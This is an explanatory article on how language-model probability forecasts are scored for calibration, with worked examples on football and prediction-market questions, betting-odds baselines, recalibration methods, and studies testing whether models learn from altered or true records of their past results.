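# Calibration and overconfidence in language-model forecasts, and whether models learn from their own errors

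## What calibration means and how probability forecasts are scored

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast an event by giving it a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Meteorologists and psychologists developed most of the tests for calibration decades before language models existed, and researchers now apply them to models' forecasts of elections, football matches and their own success at a task.

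In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four commercial assistants to forecast each match about a day beforehand. For Brazil against Norway, one assistant gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won 2–1. A 20% chance means that Norway wins one such match in five, so this result doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A single result can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, and testing any other probability requires many forecasts taken together.

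### Calibration is not the same as knowing which events will happen

Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen, and that the available information splits the 100 into two groups of 50. In the likelier group 40 events happen, and in the other group 10 do. The table compares four forecasters of these events. Its error and score columns use measures defined below.

| Forecaster | Says for the likelier 50 | Says for the other 50 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
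|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Calibrated and informative | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.592 |

The uninformative forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half of all the events happen, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The overconfident forecaster discriminates exactly as well as the calibrated one, but its probabilities are too extreme.

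AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. For example, three events that happened might have forecasts of 90%, 60% and 40%, and two that did not might have forecasts of 50% and 20%. The forecasts rank five of the six pairs correctly (the exception is 40% against 50%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Halving every forecast would not change the AUROC, which is why the last three rows of the table have the same value.

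Overconfidence means being right less often than one's stated probabilities imply. Someone who gives 5% to events that happen 20% of the time is also overconfident, because they are too sure that the events will not happen. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard measure from psychology, mean confidence minus accuracy. A negative value means underconfidence. The eleven models in the study stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

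An average of this kind can hide errors that cancel each other out. Psychologists have known since the 1970s of a hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder and rises faster as they get easier. A test with the right mix of hard and easy questions could therefore show zero average overconfidence for a forecaster that is badly miscalibrated on both.

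### Scores for single forecasts

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination at once. For a yes/no event it is the squared distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

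Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as one who says 50%.

Football has three outcomes, so the three-way version adds up the squared distances for a win, a draw and a loss. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-SoccerArena* that a perfect forecast then scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of one third for each outcome always scores 2/3. Three-way scores are therefore not comparable with yes/no scores, and a 0.5 that is respectable for football would be very poor for yes/no questions.

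Log loss, the other common proper score, uses only the probability $p$ that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, $-\ln p$. The scores for the Brazil–Norway forecast depend on the result as follows.

| Result after 90 minutes | Probability given | Three-way Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil win | 55% | 0.305 | 0.598 |
| Draw | 25% | 0.905 | 1.386 |
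| Norway win (what happened) | 20% | 1.005 | 1.609 |

The score in the last row is 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80². If the true chances were exactly 55/25/20, the expected Brier score would still be 0.595. Even a forecaster who knows the true chances can expect a poor score on a close match, so a raw score is of little use without knowing how hard the matches were to predict.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast from 90% to 99% increases the yes/no Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. The two scores can also rank forecasters differently. In the table of four forecasters, the overconfident one has a better Brier score than the underconfident one but a worse log loss.

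To allow for difficulty, researchers compare a forecaster with a reference on the same events. The Brier skill score is

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier of the reference}}$$

so that 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. Over the 104 World Cup matches, Ding and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.469 for the betting market. Against the uniform forecast's 0.667 this is a skill of 0.30. The best assistant's 0.471 gives almost the same skill against the uniform forecast, but a hair below zero against the market. Whether a model "has skill" depends heavily on the choice of reference.

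The yes/no Brier score also splits into three parts, a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the overall frequency, and uncertainty depends only on the events. For the overconfident forecaster in the table, these are 0.0225, 0.09 and 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

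Forecasts can have lower calibration error than others and still get a worse Brier score, because their resolution is lower. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two measures of confidence on 842 questions that small open models had answered: confidence expressed in words, converted to probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. The verbal measure had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but it also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its probabilities were mostly close to the overall share of right answers, much like those of the forecaster who says 50% to everything.

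### Expected calibration error and its trouble with small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most widely reported measure of calibration. One sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{frequency}_m - \text{mean forecast}_m\bigr|$$

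The overconfident forecaster has two bins of 50 forecasts each. The gaps are |0.80 − 0.95| and |0.20 − 0.05|, so the ECE is 0.15. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For three-way forecasts, researchers often compute ECE on the top pick only, which ignores how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between the other two outcomes. This could explain how the assistant with the best ECE at the World Cup also had the worst Brier score.

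The bigger problem is that luck alone can raise ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 104 forecasts, all close to 60%, which are split into five bins of about 21. About 12.6 events should happen in each bin, but the actual count will typically be off by about 1.8, which is a gap of about 0.085. Because ECE uses absolute values, bins that run high don't cancel bins that run low, so the forecaster's expected ECE is also about 0.085. With ten bins it rises to roughly 0.12. With five bins and ten times as many forecasts, it falls to about 0.027.

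Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They drew a million samples of size 200 from a perfectly calibrated model, and the usual 15-bin ECE was repeatedly large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows mathematically that, above 50% accuracy, the bias is smaller for more accurate models. In the example above, the spurious ECE would fall to about 0.05 if the true chance were 90% instead of 60%. Two equally well calibrated forecasters can therefore get different ECEs just because one had easier questions.

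Bins with equal numbers of forecasts reduce the bias, as do estimators that subtract the expected noise. Using too few bins can make the ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same bin cancel out. For a small sample, mean confidence minus accuracy is often a more sensible measure. It averages zero for a calibrated forecaster, but it is still noisy, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points for 104 forecasts at 60%. The four World Cup assistants had ECEs between 0.068 and 0.116 on 104 matches, which is about what luck alone could produce, so the order among them deserves little weight.

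### Where a model's probability comes from

All of these measures are calculated from a probability. There are at least three ways to get one from a language model, and they can give very different values.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number and read what the model writes. Both Ding and colleagues and Schröder and colleagues did this for the World Cup. The wording of the request matters. Schröder and colleagues collected an overall "confidence" from 0 to 1 next to the three outcome probabilities, and they do not treat it as the chance that the pick is correct. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The three measures hardly correlated. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those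 cases the same model passed on the question when a wrong answer would have lost it points.

A second method uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) records both a written rating from 1 to 10 and the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer for the same forecasting questions. Some systems combine the two methods. The one in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) weights each number the model might have written as its forecast by that number's log probability.

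A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a piece of text, and only indirectly tells us about the world. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that puts 45% on the phrase "urgent review" and 15% on "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning might shift the split to 20% and 40%. The shared meaning has a probability of 60% both times, but someone looking only at the first phrase would think the model had changed its assessment.

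The text before the answer also has a large effect on token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Token probabilities had a lower AUROC than stated confidence after the bare question (0.57 against 0.70), but a higher one after the original prompt (0.76). This makes it hard to claim that either method is better in general.

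The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names Brazil in 14 of 20 runs, this gives Brazil 70%. The counts can be misleading, because a model can describe a distribution without being able to draw from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs, but correctly gave 70/30 when asked to describe the distribution. Choosing tokens more randomly would not have helped much, because the internal probabilities were already concentrated on one option. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found that a small model put a probability of 68% on "Heads" for a coin that the prompt described as landing heads 0.5% of the time.

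Repeated sampling gave the best Brier score in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, where models answered factual and mathematical questions. An unsure model tends to give different answers to such questions when asked repeatedly. But when forecasting a football match, a model may name Brazil as the likelier winner every time and still write 55%. For that kind of question, the written probability seems more sensible to score than how often the model repeats its answer.

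### Betting odds as a yardstick

Researchers usually compare a model's forecasts with bookmakers' odds and prediction-market prices. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents implies a chance of about 8%. Decimal odds are the total payout per unit staked, and one divided by the odds gives a first estimate of the probability.

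Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on a home win, 3.60 on a draw and 4.80 on an away win. The inverses are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.208, which add up to 1.042. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.042 removes this margin and gives the market-implied probabilities of 53%, 27% and 20%. The outcome with the highest probability, here the home win, is the favourite. Margins vary. The inverse World Cup odds used by Ding and colleagues summed to 1.05 on average, while *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) removed only about 1% from Polymarket's prices for the same tournament.

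Simple division assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stakes on every outcome. Often they do not. Bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Where it holds, the odds overstate the chances of outsiders and understate those of favourites. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, found it at all five bookmakers in a set of 90,014 football matches. Their correction raises each inverse to a power before dividing by the sum. A power of 1 means no bias, and the fitted values ran from 1.06 to 1.15. For the odds above this gives:

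| Conversion | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division only | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Power of 1.06, then division | 54.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Power of 1.15, then division | 56.4% | 25.4% | 18.2% |

A 56% forecast for this favourite would look almost three points too high compared with the first row and about right compared with the last. The bias seems weaker for draws, and Goto and colleagues found that their correction predicted too few draws at four of the five bookmakers.

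The bias does not appear in every market. Hegarty and Whelan (2025), in *Forecasting soccer matches with betting odds*, confirmed a strong bias in ordinary home/draw/away odds, but could extract efficient forecasts for the same matches from the Asian handicap market, where the weaker team starts with a notional lead in goals. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* attributes the difference to the customers. An enthusiast who believes that a team with a 20% chance of winning has a 30% chance will accept poor odds on it, and retail bookmakers set their odds accordingly, whereas handicap bettors shop around for better odds.

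On Polymarket, whether longshots lose money depends on how contracts are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades. Contracts bought below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when the researchers first grouped related contracts by event. In sports, longshots made money under both main weighting methods, so a correction fitted to bookmakers' odds could adjust Polymarket's football prices in the wrong direction.

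Home advantage is the rise in a team's chance of winning that comes from playing at its own ground. The usual explanations are a familiar pitch, less travel and a friendly crowd. Bookmakers already allow for it in their odds, though some studies reviewed in *Integrity at Stake* (2026) conclude that they allow too little, and others disagree. Since home teams in league football are favourites more often than not, a model that overrates either home teams or favourites will usually appear to overrate both. Separating the two errors requires matches in which the home team is the outsider, or matches on neutral ground.

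## How much a forecaster should change after seeing its own results

A forecaster can detect a bias only from a record of many forecasts, because even well-calibrated 70% forecasts miss about 30% of the time. Even then, the right correction is usually smaller than the gap between forecasts and results, because part of that gap is luck.

### Weighing a record against an earlier belief

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 favourites, and 11 of them win. The expected number is 14, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2.05, so the result is about 1.5 standard deviations low. A calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer wins about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. It is even weaker if someone picked this group out of several because its result was bad. With ten groups of 20 such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would have at least one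 result this bad about 70% of the time.

Weak evidence should still count for something. One simple method treats the earlier belief as if it came from a number of past cases, and adds the new cases to them (statisticians call this a beta prior):

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + k}{n_0 + n}$$

The updated probability is $(n_0 p_0 + k)/(n_0 + n)$, where $p_0$ is the old probability, $n_0$ is the number of past cases it is worth, and $k$ is the number of wins in $n$ new cases. If an old probability of 70% is worth 50 past cases, it counts as 35 wins in 50. Adding 11 wins in 20 new cases gives 46/70, or 66%. If there are instead 110 wins in 200 new cases, the win rate is still 55%, but it is 4.6 standard deviations below the expected 70%, and the probability should fall to 145/250, or 58%. A single loss would lower the original 70% only to 68.6%, and a single win would raise it to 70.6%.

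The result depends on how much the earlier belief is worth:

| The 70% is worth | After 11 wins in 20 | After 110 wins in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 past cases | 60% | 56% |
| 50 past cases | 66% | 58% |
| 500 past cases | 69% | 66% |

$n_0$ should be high for a 70% taken from betting odds and low for a guess about an unfamiliar league. Nobody knows the right value for a language model's 70%, so an experiment usually can't show that 66% is right and 63% is wrong. But every value of $n_0$ gives an answer between 55% and 70%, so a model that moves to 75% or 45% after this record has made a mistake, unless it has other information.

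The formula also assumes that the results are independent. If the 20 matches involve only a few teams, and the forecaster has misjudged one of those teams, the same mistake appears in several results. The 20 results then provide less evidence than 20 independent results would.

### The log-odds recalibration rule

The formula above corrects one stated probability at a time. To correct a whole range of forecasts at once, statisticians often use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. The rule, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out for yes/no events, is

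$$\text{new log-odds} = a \times \text{old log-odds} + b$$

The parameter $a$ corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%. A value below 1 moves them towards 50%, and a value above 1 moves them further away. The parameter $b$ corrects a tendency to give events too high or too low a probability across the whole range. For example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Setting $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so the corrected forecast has odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

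| Old forecast | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 1.5, b = 0 | a = 1, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 85% |
| 70% | 60% | 78% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 13% |

A forecaster can't separate the two parameters using a record that contains only 70% forecasts. Either $a$ = 0.38 with $b$ = 0 or $a$ = 1 with $b$ = −0.52 would lower 70% to 58%. In the first case, the forecaster is overconfident about both likely and unlikely events, so a new forecast of 30% should rise to 42%. In the second, it overestimates the probability of every event, and the same forecast should fall to 20%. To know which correction to make, the forecaster needs results for both high and low forecasts.

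Researchers usually estimate $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression on past forecasts and outcomes, a method known as Platt scaling. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses it to test whether prediction-market prices are too extreme. Platt scaling can also make a large difference to a language model's score. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, and a DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from using the overall completion rate as the forecast for every trial. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.148.

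For football, *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the rule to three or more outcomes. It compares each outcome with a baseline, such as the draw, and gives each comparison its own $a$ and $b$, so home wins and away wins can have different corrections.

As long as $a$ is positive, the yes/no rule keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. If a forecaster can't tell strong favourites from weak ones, recalibration won't change that.

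### How people respond to outcome feedback

People seem to learn little about their calibration from seeing one result after another. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. Over 100 judgments, each followed by the right answer, the best-fitting $a$ averaged about 0.28, so when they gave a probability of 90%, the true frequency was only about 65%.

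The participants then made 100 more judgments and saw an AI system's prediction after each. One group saw only labels, a second saw well-calibrated probabilities that were mostly near certain, and a third saw probabilities that were too cautious for a system that was right 94% of the time. In a final test without the AI or any feedback, only the third group was clearly better calibrated. Its $a$ had risen from 0.29 to 0.55, which means that a stated 90% now corresponded to an actual frequency of about 77%. The group's ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than the other groups' did, so these participants had apparently learned to be more cautious in general but not which cells to be cautious about.

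Every participant received the right answers in the first phase, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this feedback. People were still severely overconfident after seeing 100 outcomes. According to the study's review of earlier work, neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improve people's calibration, and longer training programmes often need 100 or more judgments just to estimate a person's bias. This makes sense because one result should change a forecast only a little. To find a bias, people would have to tally results for each probability they use, and few are likely to do this in their heads.

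People who revise their forecasts can easily change them too much. *Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) followed 150 players of an online game who predicted the score of all 380 matches in a Premier League season. When players changed a prediction before kick-off, the final version was right 7.7% of the time, but the original would have been right 9.2% of the time. They generally changed the predicted number of goals by too much. These players were reacting to news or second thoughts before a match, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people use their past results.

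### What a model might do with its record

In the simplest case, the model reads its record and gives the same probabilities as before. It may do so even after writing that it has been overconfident and will be more careful. Anyone who reads only the model's comments could mistake this verbal acknowledgment for learning.

A written lesson can improve results even when its content doesn't matter. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store past experience and consult it in later tasks. In one system, which stored only summarized lessons, removing them lowered the success rate on web tasks, but corrupting them or replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference. When agents also had full records of earlier attempts, tampering with those records usually hurt performance much more than tampering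 with the lessons.

A model may also change in the wrong direction. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to write a software call after seeing it fail. Their most probable output repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the failure, mostly because the text of the call was now there to copy. A forecasting record full of 90% forecasts could similarly draw new forecasts towards 90%, even if most of the old ones were wrong.

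A change in the right direction can still be the wrong size, as a fall from 70% to 45% would be in the first example. A change that is right in both direction and size is a correct change in level, and it improves the model's calibration.

To improve discrimination, a forecaster also needs to adjust different groups of cases by different amounts. Suppose that 100 of the 200 favourites in the longer record played at home and won 70 times, while the other 100 played away and won 40 times. If the earlier belief is worth 50 cases for each group, the formula gives 70% for home favourites and 50% for away favourites. A forecaster who lowers both to 58% corrects the average but ignores the difference between home and away games.

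In models, as in people, overall confidence can change without becoming a better guide to which answers are right. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that corrective feedback on a memory task lowered models' stated confidence, but that the correctness of an answer did not significantly predict the model's confidence in it.

### The altered-record test

Researchers can distinguish these responses by asking a model the same new questions with its true record, with no record, and with a record whose outcomes they have altered. In the table below, the model gives new favourites a 70% chance of winning when it has no record. In the true record, 110 of 200 such favourites won, and in the altered one, 170 did. The percentages for mistaken responses are only illustrations.

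| Response | No record | True record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Verbal acknowledgment alone | 70% | 70%, and admits overconfidence | 70%, and admits underconfidence |
| Caution whatever the results | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong direction | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| Right direction, too large | 70% | 45% | 95% |
| Correct change in level | 70% | 58% | 82% |

The third row is the main reason for altering the record. An overconfident model that becomes more cautious whenever it sees a list of past forecasts will look as if it has learned. Comparing the true record with no record can't reveal this.

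How the record is altered should depend on the question being tested. Many studies shuffle the outcomes among the past cases, which leaves the total number of successes unchanged. If all 200 forecasts were 70%, a shuffled record still has 110 wins and the model should still forecast 58%, so shuffling can't test whether it corrects its level. Shuffling can test discrimination, because home and away favourites would then each win about 55 of 100, and a model that had learned from the difference between them should now give both about 60%. If the forecasts in the record vary, shuffling also makes them look uninformative, and a sensible model should then move its new forecasts towards the overall frequency.

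The two records should otherwise match. *MetaShare* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from failed attempts, puts its shuffled failures in the same place in the prompt as the real ones, under the same heading and at matched length. For forecasts, the old questions and probabilities should also stay the same, so that copying them affects both conditions equally. Any running scores must agree with the altered outcomes.

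Football forecasts have another problem, because past results also carry information about the teams. If Brazil has lost twice, a model may lower its forecast for Brazil because the losses are evidence of a weaker team, not because it is correcting its calibration. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about unrelated events, or by giving the model only its past probabilities and whether each event happened.

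A model's forecasts also vary from run to run. In the cancer-trial study, repeated forecasts for the same trial typically had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so each condition needs several runs or many questions. An average shift from 70% to 58% would be easy to see, but showing that it improves the forecasts takes much longer. If the true chance is 58%, the shift improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0144, and it takes about 270 new events for that gain to reach twice its standard error.

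The model must not have seen the outcomes of the new events. Researchers can then split the Brier score into its parts to see what improved. A correct change in the overall level of the forecasts lowers calibration error, and better discrimination raises resolution.

A model that doesn't change its forecasts after seeing its own results may be unable to use the information in the form provided. *Predictive Credit* (2026), in which a model forecasts the results of machine-learning experiments, checks for this by giving the model the true answer as a hint. The resulting forecasts must beat those made from a description alone in at least 75% of cases.

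### Studies with altered feedback

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) was an early test of whether models learn from their own results. Models chose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, looking for genes with a strong effect on a cell. After each round, they saw either the true results or results randomly reassigned among the genes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 effective genes per dataset with true results and 54 with reassigned ones. Two small open models also did no better with true results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu concluded that the models were relying on what they already knew about genes.

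A newer model did benefit from seeing its true results on a similar task. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all three conditions. It found an average of 29.3 effective genes with true results, 20.4 with none and 18.4 with shuffled ones. The older Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 with true results and 20.1 with none, which was not a significant difference. But about 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not on the list it had to choose from, and the system replaced them at random, so the model may have learned something from the results and been unable to act on it. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) also found that current models benefit from seeing results, though much less than a system trained specifically to use them.

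*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a record of how well four ways of collecting data had scored and asked it to choose among them. Swapping the scores between methods changed about 81% of its choices, after a correction for random variation. Moving the records around with their scores intact changed none. In a longer task, the model could run three new experiments before submitting a final design, but false scores in its initial record still lowered the design's quality from 0.618 to 0.359. A random search that started from the same false scores reached 0.443.

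The model couldn't have known that the scores were false, so following them was not obviously a mistake. The result shows that the model used the record, but not whether it gave the record the right weight. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) makes the same reservation about its own experiment, in which a DeepSeek model chose settings for training a neural network. Reassigning past scores changed the model's next choice, and rewriting the same scores in scientific notation did not. The paper points out that this doesn't show the response was rational.

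All of these experiments tested choices. To choose well, a model only has to notice which option did best, but to correct a probability it also has to judge how large its error was and how much of it was luck. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did test stated confidence, by placing a model's scored quiz record in its prompt. It compared this with giving no record, but not with giving a record with altered outcomes, so some of the reported improvement could come from general caution.

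## Prediction-market questions: KalshiBench and the live forecasting benchmarks

Prediction markets are a convenient source of test questions for language models because each question has written rules for deciding the outcome and a price that can be compared with the model's forecast. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and found all five models overconfident. The published calibration errors make this overconfidence look much larger than it was, because most of the models used the confidence scale in a way the scoring didn't allow for. The best forecasting systems of 2026, which can look up news and often market prices, do about as well as expert human forecasters.

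### KalshiBench's questions and results

Nel collected 1,531 resolved yes/no questions, with no more than two from any recurring series. Nel kept only questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models, so that no model could have seen the outcomes in training. Nel then picked 300 of these at random. They closed over 46 days. Sports accounted for 28% of the questions, politics for 18% and entertainment for 16%, and 40% of all the questions resolved "yes".

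The models received each question and its rules, but no news, search tool or market price. Claude Opus 4.5 had a training cutoff in April 2025, so it forecast events in October and November without information from the previous half-year. Each model wrote out its reasoning, answered "yes" or "no", and rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

| Model | Right answers | Brier score | Skill against base rate | ECE | Wrong when over 90% sure |
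|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.120 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 0.284 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 0.297 | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 0.298 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 0.395 | 27.7% |

Someone who answered "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time. The base-rate forecast, which gives every question a 40% chance of "yes", has a Brier score of 0.241, and only Claude beat it. Claude's lead of 0.014 is about one standard error, so 300 questions are too few to show that Claude had any skill by this measure.

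When models gave an answer more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, while a calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time. Some of these error rates are based on few forecasts. DeepSeek's 14.7% is 5 mistakes in 34, where a calibrated forecaster would make about two, so the difference could easily be chance. Claude made about 10 mistakes in 50, where two or three would be expected, and that difference is much harder to explain by chance.

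### Two readings of the confidence scale

The number was supposed to be the probability of "yes", so a model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10. But the prompt also told models that if they were 70% confident, they should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like confidence in whichever answer they chose. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its answer. The scoring treated a correct "no" with a confidence of 90 as a 90% forecast of "yes", which has a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

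DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen apparently switched between the two readings. Only Claude's numbers mostly matched its answers. Nel's average confidence figures avoid the problem because they count a 10 as 90% confidence in "no", so they are the same on either reading. Subtracting the share of right answers from these figures gives a fairer measure of overconfidence.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
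|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

When GPT-5.2 was at least 90% confident, its answers were right about 72% of the time, not 34% as Nel reports. The 34% is the share of those questions that resolved "yes". If GPT-5.2's numbers are read as confidence in its answers, its ECE is roughly 0.15 and its Brier score is roughly 0.25, close to that of the base-rate forecast. Claude's ECE on the same basis is about 0.09, so GPT-5.2 was not three times as badly calibrated as Claude, though it was still clearly overconfident.

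Claude's published ECE of 0.120 is also partly due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster making the same 300 forecasts would average about 0.06. Its errors do have a plausible pattern. Of the 36 events it gave about a 5% chance, 7 happened, and of the 34 it gave about a 57% chance, only 12 did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an error like the second in three models that answered resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Events that a model gave about a 50% chance usually happened less than half the time, and all three models overestimated probabilities on average.

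### Whether longer reasoning harms calibration

Nel concluded that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which used extended reasoning and wrote far more than the other models, had the highest ECE. But most of that ECE came from the confidence scale, and the models came from different companies and differ in much more than how long they reason. Running the same model at different reasoning settings would be a better test.

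Metaculus ran some models at two reasoning settings in a tournament from January to April 2026. It entered 65 of its own bots, which all used the same prompt to get forecasts from a language model. The tournament's scores compare each bot with the others and, like log loss, heavily penalize overconfidence. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points per question over 297 questions, compared with 6.5 at its default setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 with extended reasoning and 6.2 without. The confidence intervals overlap, so these results don't prove that reasoning helped, but they show no sign of the harm that Nel describes.

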